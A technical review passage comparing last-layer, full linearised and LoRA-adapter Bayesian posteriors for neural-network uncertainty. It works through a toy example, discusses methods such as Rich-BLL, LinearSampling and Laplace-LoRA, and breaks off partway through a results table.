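Suppose training ends at w = 1 and v = (1, 0), all 100 training examples are at x = (1, 0), and the prior and noise variances are 1. The feature is then x₁, and the gradient with respect to v is (x₁, x₂). The formulas give a last-layer variance of x₁²/101 and a full linearised variance of 2x₁²/201 + x₂².

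| Input | Feature | Last-layer variance | Full linearised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0.248 | 0.249 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.0099 | 1.01 |
| (1, 5) | 1 | 0.0099 | 25.01 |

The second input was zero throughout training, so the data contain no information about v₂. The values v₂ = 1 and v₂ = −1 fit the data equally well, but at (1, 5) they give outputs of 6 and −4. The last-layer posterior fixes v₂ at zero, so its variance at (1, 5) is 1/101, the same as at the training point.

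Multiplying the last-layer variances by about 2,500 would raise the variance at (1, 5) to 25, but it would also raise the variance at the training point to 25. The inputs would still be ranked incorrectly, because the last-layer posterior gives (5, 0) the highest variance of the four, while the full posterior gives (1, 5) a variance about 100 times as high as that of (5, 0). Changing the prior scale while keeping the noise fixed can reorder inputs that have different features, but no choice of prior scale or noise can give (1, 5) and (1, 0) different last-layer variances.

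At the training point, the full variance is only 0.5% larger than the last-layer variance. The gap can therefore be almost zero when averaged over familiar inputs, as in Raha and colleagues' theorem, even if it is very large on unfamiliar ones.

The 25 in the full posterior's variance at (1, 5) comes entirely from the assumed prior variance of v₂, so it does not measure the true error either. With a prior variance of 0.01 for the backbone weights, the variance there would be about 0.26. Linearisation also distorts the result. If the labels average 1 and the prior is centred on zero, an exact Bayesian calculation gives about 35, because w can be larger than 1 if v₁ is smaller, and a larger w amplifies the uncertainty about v₂. The full posterior does correctly reflect that the data provide no test of the network's response to x₂.

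### Experiments with the extra variance

Bobby He and colleagues tested whether the earlier layers' variance is useful by adding it to deep ensembles. Before training, they added to each member's output a fixed random function whose variance matches the earlier layers' share of the kernel. In the infinite-width limit, the trained members are samples from the full posterior.

One test used data on US flight delays in 2008. The ensembles trained on the first 700,000 flights, then predicted delays for batches of 100,000 flights from later and later in the year. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones when the data had changed little or not at all, but did better than them as the data drifted further from the training period.

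In a second test, networks trained on handwritten digits also received images of letters, so any confident answer on a letter was a mistake. Among predictions above 60% confidence, the modified ensembles had an error more than 15% lower than the alternatives, but their error on the digits was about 0.2% higher. With photographs from CIFAR-10 and unfamiliar images of house numbers, errors at a given confidence did not clearly differ between the methods.

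This pattern fits the theory, since the extra variance makes predictions more cautious, which helps when the inputs have changed but hurts somewhat when they have not. He and colleagues say that one cannot generally know when the extra caution will help, because real models never match their assumptions exactly. For classification, they also had to scale the kernel to match the size of the labels, and this setting affected the balance between performance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They compared their method with ordinary ensembles, so the results do not show how a well-tuned last-layer posterior would have performed.

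Foong and colleagues tested regression methods on tabular data with gaps in the training set. For each input variable, they sorted the examples by that variable, trained on the lowest and highest thirds, and tested on the middle third. The ordinary network failed badly on two datasets, one about the energy use of buildings and one about naval engines. Only the linearised posterior over all the weights avoided such failures and also did well on ordinary test data. The networks had just 50 units in each hidden layer, and the test did not include a last-layer posterior. The results favour the full posterior over the alternatives tried, but do not show that its advantage came from including the earlier layers.

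Raha and colleagues compared subsets of the weights with the full linearised posterior more directly. One network, with 98,801 weights, predicted a song's release year from 90 audio measurements. Another, with 1.73 million weights, sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups. For each test input, they computed the difference between the standard deviations from the full posterior and from a subset of the weights.

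The last layers had only 201 and 65 weights. Choosing a similar number of weights with the largest average gradients matched or beat using the last layer, and adding more weights this way further reduced the difference from the full posterior. Adding weights layer by layer, backwards from the output, helped much less. The last layer is therefore not an especially good subset for reproducing the full posterior, although it is convenient because its gradients are already available as the features. The measure compares the size of the uncertainty with that of the full posterior, so a smaller difference does not necessarily mean that a method is better at finding errors.

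### Putting earlier-layer variance into the last layer

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues try to recover the earlier layers' contribution without computing a posterior over every weight. Their method, *Rich-BLL*, short for richer Bayesian last layer, leaves the trained network unchanged. It assumes that the backbone gradient is roughly a linear function of the features:

ψ(x) ≈ Aφ(x)

If the backbone has m weights, A has m rows and r columns. The fitting procedure has four steps:

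1. Compute the features φ(xₙ) and backbone gradients ψ(xₙ) of the training examples.
2. Choose A by least squares, minimising Σₙ ‖ψ(xₙ) − Aφ(xₙ)‖².
3. Find a triangular matrix L such that LLᵀ = I + AᵀA.
4. Run ordinary Bayesian linear regression on the transformed features Lᵀφ(x).

For a big network, the matrix A would be far too large to store, but the method needs only the r-by-r matrix AᵀA. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues estimate AᵀA by compressing each gradient with a random projection, which approximately preserves dot products. They can also estimate A and the posterior from a random subset of the training data.

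With prior variance 1, the resulting epistemic variance is

φᵀ( ΦᵀΦ/σ² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹ )⁻¹φ

The only change from the ordinary last-layer formula is that (I + AᵀA)⁻¹ replaces I. Rich-BLL is therefore a last-layer posterior whose prior covariance is I + AᵀA instead of I. This prior gives more variance to directions in feature space associated with large backbone gradients.

The matrix AᵀA has no negative eigenvalues, so the new prior has at least as much variance as the old one in every direction. A wider prior cannot narrow the posterior here, which proves the paper's theorem that the variance is never lower than that of the standard last layer. If AᵀA were a multiple of I, the method would only increase the prior scale. Otherwise, it can also change how inputs with different features rank by variance.

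Once L is known, fitting the posterior takes about as much computation as it does for the ordinary last layer, but the first step also needs gradients. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so for a large model, collecting both features and gradients would take about three times as much computation as collecting features alone. This step happens only once, and a subset of the examples may be enough. New inputs need only a forward pass.

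Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested regression on five small tabular datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 50 units and averaging over 20 random seeds. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test data (lower is better). VBLL was trained together with the backbone.

| Dataset | Standard last layer | Rich-BLL | VBLL | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (house prices) | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.75 | 2.48 |
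| Concrete (strength) | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 | 3.15 |
| Energy (use in buildings) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Power (plant output) | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| Wine (quality) | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

Rich-BLL beat the standard last layer on all five datasets. The largest gain, 0.29 on Concrete, is well outside the standard errors of 0.03 and 0.06. The result on Boston is less certain. Rich-BLL scored 2.62 there in the main experiment, using 40% of the training data. In a separate test of different subset sizes, it scored 2.79 with 50% to 90% of the data, no better than the standard last layer.

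The standard last layer and Rich-BLL take their mean predictions from the same kind of trained backbone, so differences between them should come from the variance. Negative log-likelihood cannot show whether Rich-BLL ranked inputs better by uncertainty or only corrected variances that were too small everywhere. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues describe estimating or tuning the noise variance but not the prior scale. A standard last layer with a tuned prior scale, or with its variance multiplied by a fitted constant, would have been a useful comparison.

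The tests of Rich-BLL on unfamiliar inputs measure how well its variance ranks them above familiar ones, so scaling every variance by a constant cannot explain the gains. With a network trained on red wines, Rich-BLL's variance separated white wines from red ones with an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.88 for the standard last layer, averaged over 10 seeds. VBLL reached 0.95 by training the backbone together with a posterior over the last layer alone, so most of the improvement was available without representing any uncertainty about the earlier layers.

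The image experiment used a convolutional network with about 5 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, and used the variance of the predicted class's logit to recognise unfamiliar pictures. The version of Rich-BLL in the table uses a subset of the training data.

| Method | ECE | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard last layer | 0.046 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.044 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
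| Rich-BLL | 0.029 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | 0.013 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

*Dropout* randomly switches off units during training and, here, also during prediction, so repeated runs give different predictions. It was slightly better than Rich-BLL on house numbers and much better calibrated, but it needs several passes through the network for each input.

On house numbers, Rich-BLL beat the standard last layer by 0.03, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.01 respectively, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. The methods also used a fixed noise variance of 0.1. The comparison did not include the confidence of an ordinary network. In Harrison and colleagues' experiments on the same two image collections, that baseline did better than every method in this table, though with a different architecture.

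None of these benchmark comparisons included the full linearised posterior that Rich-BLL approximates. They show that a different last-layer prior can help in small networks, but not how much of the full posterior's ranking that prior recovers.

Rich-BLL cannot recover all the uncertainty that the earlier layers add, because it computes its variance from φ(x) and so always gives two inputs with identical features the same variance. In the three-weight network, every training example has feature 1 and backbone gradient (1, 0), so least squares gives A = (1, 0)ᵀ and a prior variance of 2. At (1, 0), Rich-BLL gives a variance of 2/201, which equals the full linearised variance. At (1, 5), the feature is still 1, so Rich-BLL gives 2/201 again, but the full linearised variance is 25.01.

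Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues bound the error of their approximation using the part of the gradient that Aφ misses on the training examples and on the test inputs. They find that a few directions account for most of the variation in the gradients, and take this as a sign that both errors should be small. They acknowledge that the features may not capture these directions. In the three-weight network, the error is zero on all 100 training examples. At (1, 5), the true backbone gradient is (1, 5) and the approximation is (1, 0), so the error is 5, which checking the training data could not reveal.

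## The argument that the last layer is enough

A full linearised posterior can capture uncertainty that a last-layer posterior misses, but how much this helps in real networks is an empirical question. At the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Wilson and colleagues made the most detailed case that the benefit is negligible. They argue that linearised models allow a fair comparison because the full and last-layer versions differ only in which weights vary. They judge each version by its Bayes free energy, a measure of how well a probabilistic model accounts for its data. For networks with random weights, this measure favours the full network only when training examples far outnumber features, and they find that the advantage disappears after training. In their experiments on tables, images and text, the two versions perform about equally well.

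### The choice of linearised models

Wilson and colleagues knew of only one earlier direct comparison of the full and last-layer linearised posteriors, on a one-dimensional toy problem. For large networks, most software also needs Kronecker or diagonal approximations to the covariance, so a difference between the two posteriors could come from the approximation. Using one sampling method for both avoids much of this problem.

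The choice also narrows the conclusion, because a linearised posterior, unlike a deep ensemble, covers only small changes to the features around a single trained solution. Even if the two linearised posteriors matched exactly, that would not show whether a second training run would have learned different features.

### What free energy measures

The Bayes free energy is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower is better. Let G be the N-by-N matrix of kernel values between training examples, and let m be the vector of predictions before the Bayesian step. The model then expects the labels y to have covariance C = s²G + σ²I, where s² is the prior variance and σ² the noise variance, and the free energy is

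F = ½(y − m)ᵀC⁻¹(y − m) + ½ log det C + (N/2) log 2π

The first term is small when the labels are consistent with the model's predictions. The log-determinant grows as the model spreads probability over a wider range of label patterns, because each pattern then gets less.

Wilson and colleagues argue that if a model has low free energy, the functions that remain plausible after training fit the data well, so their disagreement at a new input should be a better guide to what is unknown. Free energy is also closely related to cross-validation on the training data.

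However, the only inputs in the formula are the training inputs. In the three-weight network from the previous section, all 100 training examples are at (1, 0), where the last-layer kernel is 1 and the full kernel is 2. Doubling the last layer's prior variance makes C the same for both models, so their free energies are equal whatever the labels are. At (1, 5), the last-layer model's variance is then 2/201, while the full model's is still 25.01. Two models with the same free energy can therefore have variances that differ by a factor of about 2,500 at an unfamiliar input.

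### The theorem about random networks

The theorem describes a network with one output as the number of examples N and the width of every layer grow together in fixed proportions. It assumes that:

- every weight is an independent standard Gaussian,
- the activation function is twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU,
- the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, and
- every label is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian, unrelated to its input.

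Under these assumptions, the free energy per example converges to a value given by a set of equations. For Gaussian inputs, it is always above ½(1 + log 2π), or about 1.42.

That bound is the average score of a model that treats each label as an independent draw from a standard Gaussian, which is what the labels are. When the layers are much wider than N, both kernels approach the bound, provided that the noise variance is below 1 and the prior scale is right. In this limit G becomes proportional to the identity matrix, so the model treats the training inputs as unrelated and learns nothing about one label from another, which is correct because the labels are independent.

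The kernels differ when N is much larger than the width. The last-layer kernel has rank at most r, the number of features, so it can explain only r of the N independent directions in which the labels vary. It has to attribute the rest to noise, and its free energy per example approaches

½(1/σ² + log σ² + log 2π)

This value is 1.57 with a noise variance of 0.5 and 48.6 with a noise variance of 0.01. The full network still has more weights than examples, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. With a suitable prior scale, the full network can reach 1.42.

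This situation is common in practice. Wilson and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 2,048 features that developers usually train on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. But the full network's advantage in the theorem is that it can fit random labels with too small a noise variance. With σ² at its true value of 1, the formula gives 1.42 for the last layer as well. The advantage is weak evidence for the full network, and the parity in wide networks is equally weak evidence for the last layer, because neither involves a pattern that a network could learn.

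Wilson and colleagues also compare very wide networks with very narrow ones. The wide network has the lower free energy for more prior and noise settings under the last-layer kernel than under the full kernel, which they interpret as greater robustness. The difference arises partly because the last-layer kernel does so badly in narrow networks.

### What happens after training

To test whether the full network keeps its advantage, Wilson and colleagues recomputed both free energies as they trained small networks, using each network's own predictions as m. On artificial data, two image collections and several tabular datasets, the last layer's free energy started above the full network's and ended below it. The data-fit term fell to zero for both kernels, while the log-determinant barely changed and was lower for the last layer.

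The last-layer approximation's better score follows from the formula. The full kernel matrix is the last-layer matrix plus the contribution of the earlier layers, which has no negative eigenvalues. With equal prior and noise variances, as in most of these experiments, the full log-determinant is therefore never smaller than the last-layer one. If the network also fits its labels perfectly, only the log-determinant differs, so the last-layer approximation always scores at least as well.

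By the same arithmetic, a model with no weight uncertainty would score even better. Suppose the network fits a single training example exactly, with a noise variance of 0.001, a prior variance of 1, and kernel values of 1 for the last layer and 2 for the full network. Leaving out the constant, the free energy is 0.35 for the full posterior, 0.0005 for the last-layer posterior and −3.45 for a network with fixed weights. The free energy rewards confidence on the training set because the labels have already determined m, so it no longer measures how well the model predicted the labels before it was fitted to them.

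A calculation with m set to zero is more informative, because the kernel alone then has to fit the labels. The data-fit term still fell during training. This suggests that training aligns the features with the task, which makes a linear layer on those features a better model than the random-network theory implies. The features were learned from the same labels, though, so this result also concerns familiar data.

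Wilson and colleagues also cite a proof that, for two-layer networks trained with small gradient steps, the eigenvalues of both kernels stay the same in the theorem's limit. This means the theorem covers a trained network facing a new task with random labels. They acknowledge that the proof does not extend to stochastic gradient descent or Adam, the usual training methods.

### Sampling without noise

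Their algorithm, LinearSampling, draws samples from either posterior without storing a covariance matrix:

1. Draw starting weights from a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with variance s².
2. Use gradient descent to fit the linearised network to the training labels, or to the trained network's own logits in classification.
3. Repeat, typically 10 times, and use the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty.

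Gradient descent on a linear model changes only the combinations of weights that affect the training outputs. The others keep their random starting values, which produces the spread among the samples. If gradient descent converges, the samples follow the exact posterior for a noise variance of zero. The variance at a new input is then s² times the squared length of the part of its feature vector that is orthogonal to every training feature vector.

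For a last layer, the part of an input's feature vector outside the span of the training features usually has length zero. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so 2,048 training examples with linearly independent features span the feature space and make the noiseless variance zero for every input. Wilson and colleagues therefore require the features to be *rank-deficient*, meaning that the training examples leave some directions of feature space empty. The full network meets the corresponding condition more easily, but it also needs rank deficiency on ImageNet, where it has about 25 million weights and 1.28 billion training logits to fit.

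Their appendix examines whether real features are rank-deficient and finds that they are only nearly so. Many directions have tiny but nonzero variation in the training data. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to rounding error and cite evidence that trained networks represent data in few dimensions. What produces the spread in practice is that gradient descent is slow along these directions. If ℓ is the learning rate and λ the eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ for a direction, the remaining variance after t steps is

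s²(1 − ℓλ)²ᵗ

Suppose each step removes 1% of the deviation along one direction and 0.01% along another. After 500 steps, the variance along the first direction has almost vanished, while the variance along the second is still 90% of its starting value.

Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as a noise variance. In an ordinary last-layer posterior, the variance in the same direction is s²/(1 + s²λ/σ²), which also stays near s² when λ is small. Both give high uncertainty to inputs whose features point in directions that varied little during training, which is reasonable. But with early stopping, the learning rate and the number of steps determine which directions count as empty, and these settings differed between the methods. On CIFAR-10, both ran for two passes over the data, but the learning rate was ten times as high for the last layer. The experiments therefore compare two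 samplers stopped at different points, so small differences between them are weak evidence about the exact posteriors.

### Regression, images and film reviews

The regression tests used nine standard datasets, with ten random splits for each except the largest, Song, which had three. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on test data.

| Dataset | Full network | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | −0.32 ± 0.50 | −0.56 ± 0.22 |
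| Energy | −2.40 ± 0.21 | −2.56 ± 0.19 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −0.80 ± 0.03 | −0.83 ± 0.02 |
| Naval | −2.55 ± 0.13 | −2.66 ± 0.17 |
| Power | −0.89 ± 0.02 | −0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Protein | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.03 |
| Song | 0.65 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.02 |
| Wine | 0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.31 ± 0.07 |
| Yacht | −1.56 ± 2.32 | −2.20 ± 1.21 |

The last layer did better on seven of the nine datasets, though only the gap on Song is large compared with the variation between runs. Wilson and colleagues had first scaled each method's variance to minimise calibration error on validation data. This is sensible, since any user would do the same, but it removes the overall difference in variance that a full posterior is supposed to correct. The test inputs also came from random splits, so they resembled the training data. Given the previous section, we would expect parity under these conditions.

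The image tests covered eight combinations of network and dataset. Wilson and colleagues scored each image by the variance of the predicted class's probability or by mutual information, then measured how well the score separated correct predictions from errors and from unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC on unfamiliar images for ResNet-50, the largest network. SVHN is the collection of house numbers. The unfamiliar images for ImageNet were photographs of plants.

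| Training data | Variance: full | Variance: last layer | Mutual information: full | Mutual information: last layer | Mutual information: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.907 | 0.900 | 0.919 |
| SVHN | 0.922 | 0.904 | 0.935 | 0.906 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.838 | 0.887 | 0.878 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet | 0.796 | 0.773 | 0.895 | 0.918 | not run |

On ImageNet, the full network does better by 0.023 when uncertainty is scored by variance, and the last layer does better by the same amount when it is scored by mutual information. On CIFAR-100, the ranking under each score is reversed. The choice of score thus matters as much as the choice of posterior, and the results have no error bars.

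Any real difference between the full network and the last layer was small in these eight tests. On average, the full network was 1.2% better on unfamiliar images when uncertainty was measured by variance, and 1.8% better when it was measured by mutual information. Most of the advantage by mutual information comes from two tests with LeNet, a small early network, and it falls to about 0.5% over the other six. The last layer was about 1% better at ranking errors.

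The ensemble beat both linearised posteriors on unfamiliar images in every ResNet-50 test that included it, as measured by mutual information. It did worse on some other measures. In the SVHN test, for example, its variance ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.847, against 0.915 for the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble took almost 48 hours, whereas the full linearised posterior took under 8 minutes and the last layer took 34 seconds once the original network was ready. The two linearised posteriors may both be missing something that separate training runs capture, even though they perform about equally well.

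The only language test used GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights. Wilson and colleagues fine-tuned it to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, then measured how well the variance of the predicted probability ranked errors on familiar reviews. The results are means and standard deviations over five runs.

| | Full network | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on errors | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 0.823 ± 0.025 |
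| Time (hours) | 2.55 | 0.26 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 71 | 21 |

They report no statistical difference between the AUROCs, and the savings in time and memory are beyond doubt. But with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the full network's advantage in AUROC is roughly −0.01 to 0.05, if the runs are independent. The data are compatible with no difference and also with one large enough to matter to someone who reviews the most doubtful cases.

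The measure itself also pushes the two methods together. In a two-class problem, if p is the predicted probability and v the variance of the logit, the variance of the probability is approximately

[p(1 − p)]²v

Both posteriors are centred on the same trained network, so they share p and differ only in v. Moving p from 0.99 to 0.6 multiplies [p(1 − p)]² by almost 600. A constant v would rank the reviews exactly as the ordinary network's confidence does, and the ranking stays mostly the same unless v varies by a comparable factor. Mutual information also contains p(1 − p), but not squared. Wilson and colleagues chose the variance of probabilities over that of logits because predictions are probabilities, which is reasonable when evaluating a finished system. But finding out whether the earlier layers contribute anything would require comparing the two values of v, or at least including the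 ordinary network's confidence as a baseline, and the GPT-2 test did neither.

### Which layers need to be random

Other work supports the broader idea that a network doesn't need uncertainty about most of its weights. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) proved that a network with only n random biases can approximate any continuous conditional distribution of an n-dimensional output given the input.

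The proof treats randomness as an extra input. Any conditional distribution can be produced by applying some function to the input and independent noise. If a hidden layer preserves both the input and the noise, and the layers after it are wide enough, those layers can approximate that function. For instance, a house-price model could use the noise to choose between two separate price ranges.

The theorem requires the noise to enter before the last layer. Sharma and colleagues point out that last-layer methods generally lack this flexibility in regression, because Gaussian weights in the last layer can produce only Gaussian outputs. Classification is an exception because an ordinary network can already output any set of class probabilities, even without weight uncertainty. The theorem also covers only which distributions a network can represent, not whether training will find them or whether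 the spread will reflect a lack of data.

In more relevant experiments, they trained a large image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a mean-field variational method and varied which layers were random.

| Random layers | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.862 |
| All | 0.214 | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 0.187 | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 0.189 | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 0.168 | 0.834 |

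Making every layer random gave the worst result, but making only the output layer random did not beat the ordinary network on either dataset. The best result came from including a block of earlier layers. With a Laplace approximation, the input and output layers together slightly outperformed the full network while treating 900 times fewer weights as uncertain. With a method that fits a Gaussian to the path of gradient descent, the input layer and first block did better than the full network. These results count against both the need for a full posterior and singling out the last layer.

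A full-network method may also score poorly because it approximates the posterior badly. Sharma and colleagues examined samples from an earlier project that used 512 specialised processors to approximate the posterior of one CIFAR-10 network as accurately as possible. Three independent sampling runs gave the same prediction on 90% of ordinary test images, but on less than 60% under certain image corruptions. When they resampled from a single run, agreement stayed above 94%, so the small number of samples does not explain the gap. Each run had explored only part of the posterior. If that much computation is not enough to explore the whole posterior, results from methods that use less computation cannot show that the exact full posterior has no advantage.

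### An earlier comparison with mixed results

Wilson and colleagues cite *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that the last layer performs about as well as a full Bayesian network. Its results depend heavily on the dataset and the measure.

Brosse and colleagues started from a trained network and varied either its last layer or all its layers using four methods: dropout, retraining on random resamples of the data, snapshots from continued gradient descent, and snapshots from Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to each gradient step. To measure the ranking of errors, they let the classifier answer only its most confident cases, recorded the error rate among those answers, and averaged this rate over all possible cut-offs. The table gives this average in thousandths, and lower is better.

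| Method | Digits: last layer | Digits: full | CIFAR-10: last layer | CIFAR-10: full | CIFAR-100: last layer | CIFAR-100: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.87 | 0.48 | 6.56 | 7.12 | 91.0 | 95.9 |
| Resampling | 0.74 | 0.56 | 6.60 | 7.14 | 92.0 | 102 |
| Gradient descent | 0.76 | 0.54 | 6.56 | 6.69 | 90.9 | 96.9 |
| Langevin dynamics | 0.73 | 0.67 | 6.51 | 7.44 | 91.5 | 109 |

All four methods did better on handwritten digits when applied to the full network. On both sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the last-layer versions did better. But they improved on the ordinary network's scores of 6.66 and 92.5 by only about 1% to 2%, and the full-network versions did worse than the ordinary network.

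Some of that harm was a loss of accuracy, which the measure also penalises. On CIFAR-100, the Langevin method classified 70.7% of images correctly when it varied only the last layer and 67.7% when it varied the whole network. Brosse and colleagues suggest that many different sets of features can solve an easy task such as digit recognition, so exploring them reveals useful disagreement. On a harder task, small random changes may damage good features. They add that an ensemble of separately trained networks might avoid this damage, but they did not test one.

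Other measures favoured the full network more often. With gradient-descent snapshots on CIFAR-100, its calibration error was 0.096, about half the last layer's 0.18. In a test that trained on half of the digits and treated the rest as unfamiliar, the full network had the higher AUROC with every method, for example 0.936 against 0.895 with gradient descent. On photographs, the differences in that test were small and inconsistent. All the results come from single runs.

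The study also included ImageNet, but those experiments used only one to three new layers on top of a fixed backbone, so they did not test uncertainty in the backbone. None of the methods linearised the network, so the study provides no evidence for or against the later claim about linearised posteriors. It does show that a last-layer method can perform better because the alternative disturbs a good network, but it does not show that the features are free of uncertainty.

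### Why two papers at the same conference disagree

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, whose Rich-BLL paper also appeared at ICML 2026, reached the opposite conclusion about the earlier layers. Wilson and colleagues call Rich-BLL's transformed features ad hoc but did not test the method. Much of the disagreement comes from the groups measuring different things.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues regard Rich-BLL's extra variance as correcting an underestimate, whereas the free-energy comparison after training penalizes extra variance. Neither calculation compares the variance with actual errors on new inputs.

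The studies also treat the prior scale differently. Wilson and colleagues fitted the overall size of the variance separately for each method before measuring likelihood, while the formulas for Rich-BLL and its last-layer baseline use a prior variance of 1. If Rich-BLL's gains in negative log-likelihood come mainly from its extra variance, both regression results could be right. The standard last layer would be too confident with a prior variance of 1, and rescaling its variance would remove most of the problem.

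The methods are also hard to compare because Rich-BLL's predictive variance includes a separate noise term and LinearSampling's does not. In regression, LinearSampling's epistemic variance therefore has to cover all the error, including the randomness in the labels. The two papers share four datasets (Concrete, Energy, Power and Wine), but their likelihoods are not comparable, because they use different kinds of predictive distribution and labels on different scales.

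The baselines used so far do not settle whether a last-layer approximation is enough. The Rich-BLL benchmarks did not include the full linearised posterior, and Wilson and colleagues did not test a method that puts information from the earlier layers into the last layer's prior.

A difference in overall variance cannot explain why Rich-BLL separates white wines from red ones better, and Wilson and colleagues ran no comparable test on tabular data. Their image tests also used much larger networks. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, compared with 50 in the Rich-BLL regression networks. A wide last layer may retain enough information about an unfamiliar input to make a posterior over the earlier layers unnecessary, while a narrow one may discard it. A direct test would vary the width of one network, fit all three posteriors at each width with separately tuned prior and noise variances, and compare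 how their logit variances rank unfamiliar inputs.

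## Last-layer and adapter-level uncertainty compared in fine-tuned language models

The GPT-2 test compared a last-layer posterior with one over the whole network, which few developers could compute for a model with billions of weights. Developers usually fine-tune such a model with LoRA, so the main alternative to a last-layer posterior is an adapter-level one, over LoRA's thin matrices B and A. Fine-tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand examples also tends to make models badly overconfident, which either kind of posterior might help correct.

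### What the adapter-level methods make random

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) applied the Laplace approximation to LoRA in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. Their method, *Laplace-LoRA*, starts from an ordinary fine-tuned adapter and treats every entry of its two thin matrices, A and B, as uncertain. At rank 8, an adapter for Llama-2-7B has about 6 million such entries, too many for a full covariance matrix, so they use a Kronecker approximation for each thin matrix. One factor of each approximation is tiny, but the other would be about as large as the weight matrix that LoRA avoids training, so they keep only the larger factor's leading directions.

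To make a prediction, Laplace-LoRA linearises the network in the adapter weights. If S is the covariance of these weights and J contains the gradient of each answer's logit, the logits are Gaussian with covariance JSJᵀ. Yang and colleagues sample logits from this distribution and average the resulting probabilities. The probit formula did worse in their tests, probably because it ignores correlations between the logits.

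*BLoB*, short for Bayesian LoRA by backpropagation, learns its uncertainty during fine-tuning. As Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues explain in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), it gives each entry of A its own mean and standard deviation and leaves B fixed at a single value. With the means in a matrix M and the standard deviations in Ω, each forward pass draws fresh Gaussian noise E and uses the weights

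W₀ + B(M + Ω∘E)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. Training maximises a bound on the marginal likelihood, as VBLL does, but the noise passes through the whole network, so the bound has no closed form and BLoB has to sample it.

*ScalaBL* makes far fewer numbers random. It places r random scale factors between the two thin matrices, where r is now the rank of the adapter:

W₀ + B diag(m + ω∘e) A

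At rank 8, each adapted matrix has eight random numbers. They can strengthen or weaken the adapter's eight directions but cannot turn them.

*Training-free Bayesianisation* (TFB) adds noise to a trained adapter. It rewrites the product BA so that the singular values s₁, …, s_r of B appear explicitly, then adds noise of size σ/sᵢ to row i of the rewritten A. Multiplying by sᵢ cancels the division, so the noise in the full weight matrix has the same size in all r directions. A binary search finds the largest σ that keeps the loss on a reference set, such as the training set, within about 0.3% of its original value. TFB therefore uses the data to set only σ, whereas Laplace-LoRA uses them to estimate the uncertainty in each direction.

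*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (Xiang, Li and Lu, 2026) measures the time and memory these methods need to make predictions on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The table's second column counts the random numbers in the adapter of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 8.

| Method | Random numbers | Fitted | Passes per prediction | Time (seconds) | Memory (gigabytes) |
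|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0 | – | 1 | 8 | 17.3 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 65,536 | After training | 1, plus gradients | 40 | 42.8 |
| BLoB | 32,768 | During training | 10 | 89 | 18.8 |
| TFB | 32,768 | After training | 10 | 90 | 24.4 |
| ScalaBL | 8 | During training | 10 | 52 | 16.6 |

The three sampling methods run the entire model ten times because noise in an early layer changes the output of every later layer. A last-layer method can run the backbone once and sample only the head, and the one that Xiang and colleagues propose took 12 seconds. This speedup depends on the software reusing the backbone's output. Restricting TFB's noise to the last layer cut its time only from 90 to 80 seconds, presumably because the code still reran the backbone for every sample.

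Fitting Laplace-LoRA takes little extra computation. Yang and colleagues found that it added about 10% to the fine-tuning time even when they repeated the curvature calculation ten times. The memory needed for prediction is a bigger obstacle. Samplawski and colleagues found that it grew much faster with model size than it did for any other method they tried.

### The first direct comparison

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six datasets and compared a Laplace approximation over all the adapters with one over the output layer's adapter alone. Two of the datasets are versions of Winogrande, in which the model chooses which of two options fills a blank in a sentence. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA contain multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage. The model answers with a single letter or word, so each task is classification.

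They set the prior scale in two ways. One is to maximise the *model evidence*, the marginal likelihood of the training answers, which needs no other data. The other is to hold out 20% of the training set and minimise the NLL on that portion, which also allows a comparison with temperature scaling. The table gives the calibration error in percent for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | No correction | Evidence: last layer | Evidence: all adapters | Validation: temperature | Validation: last layer | Validation: all adapters |
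|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 31.2 | 22.8 | 2.1 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
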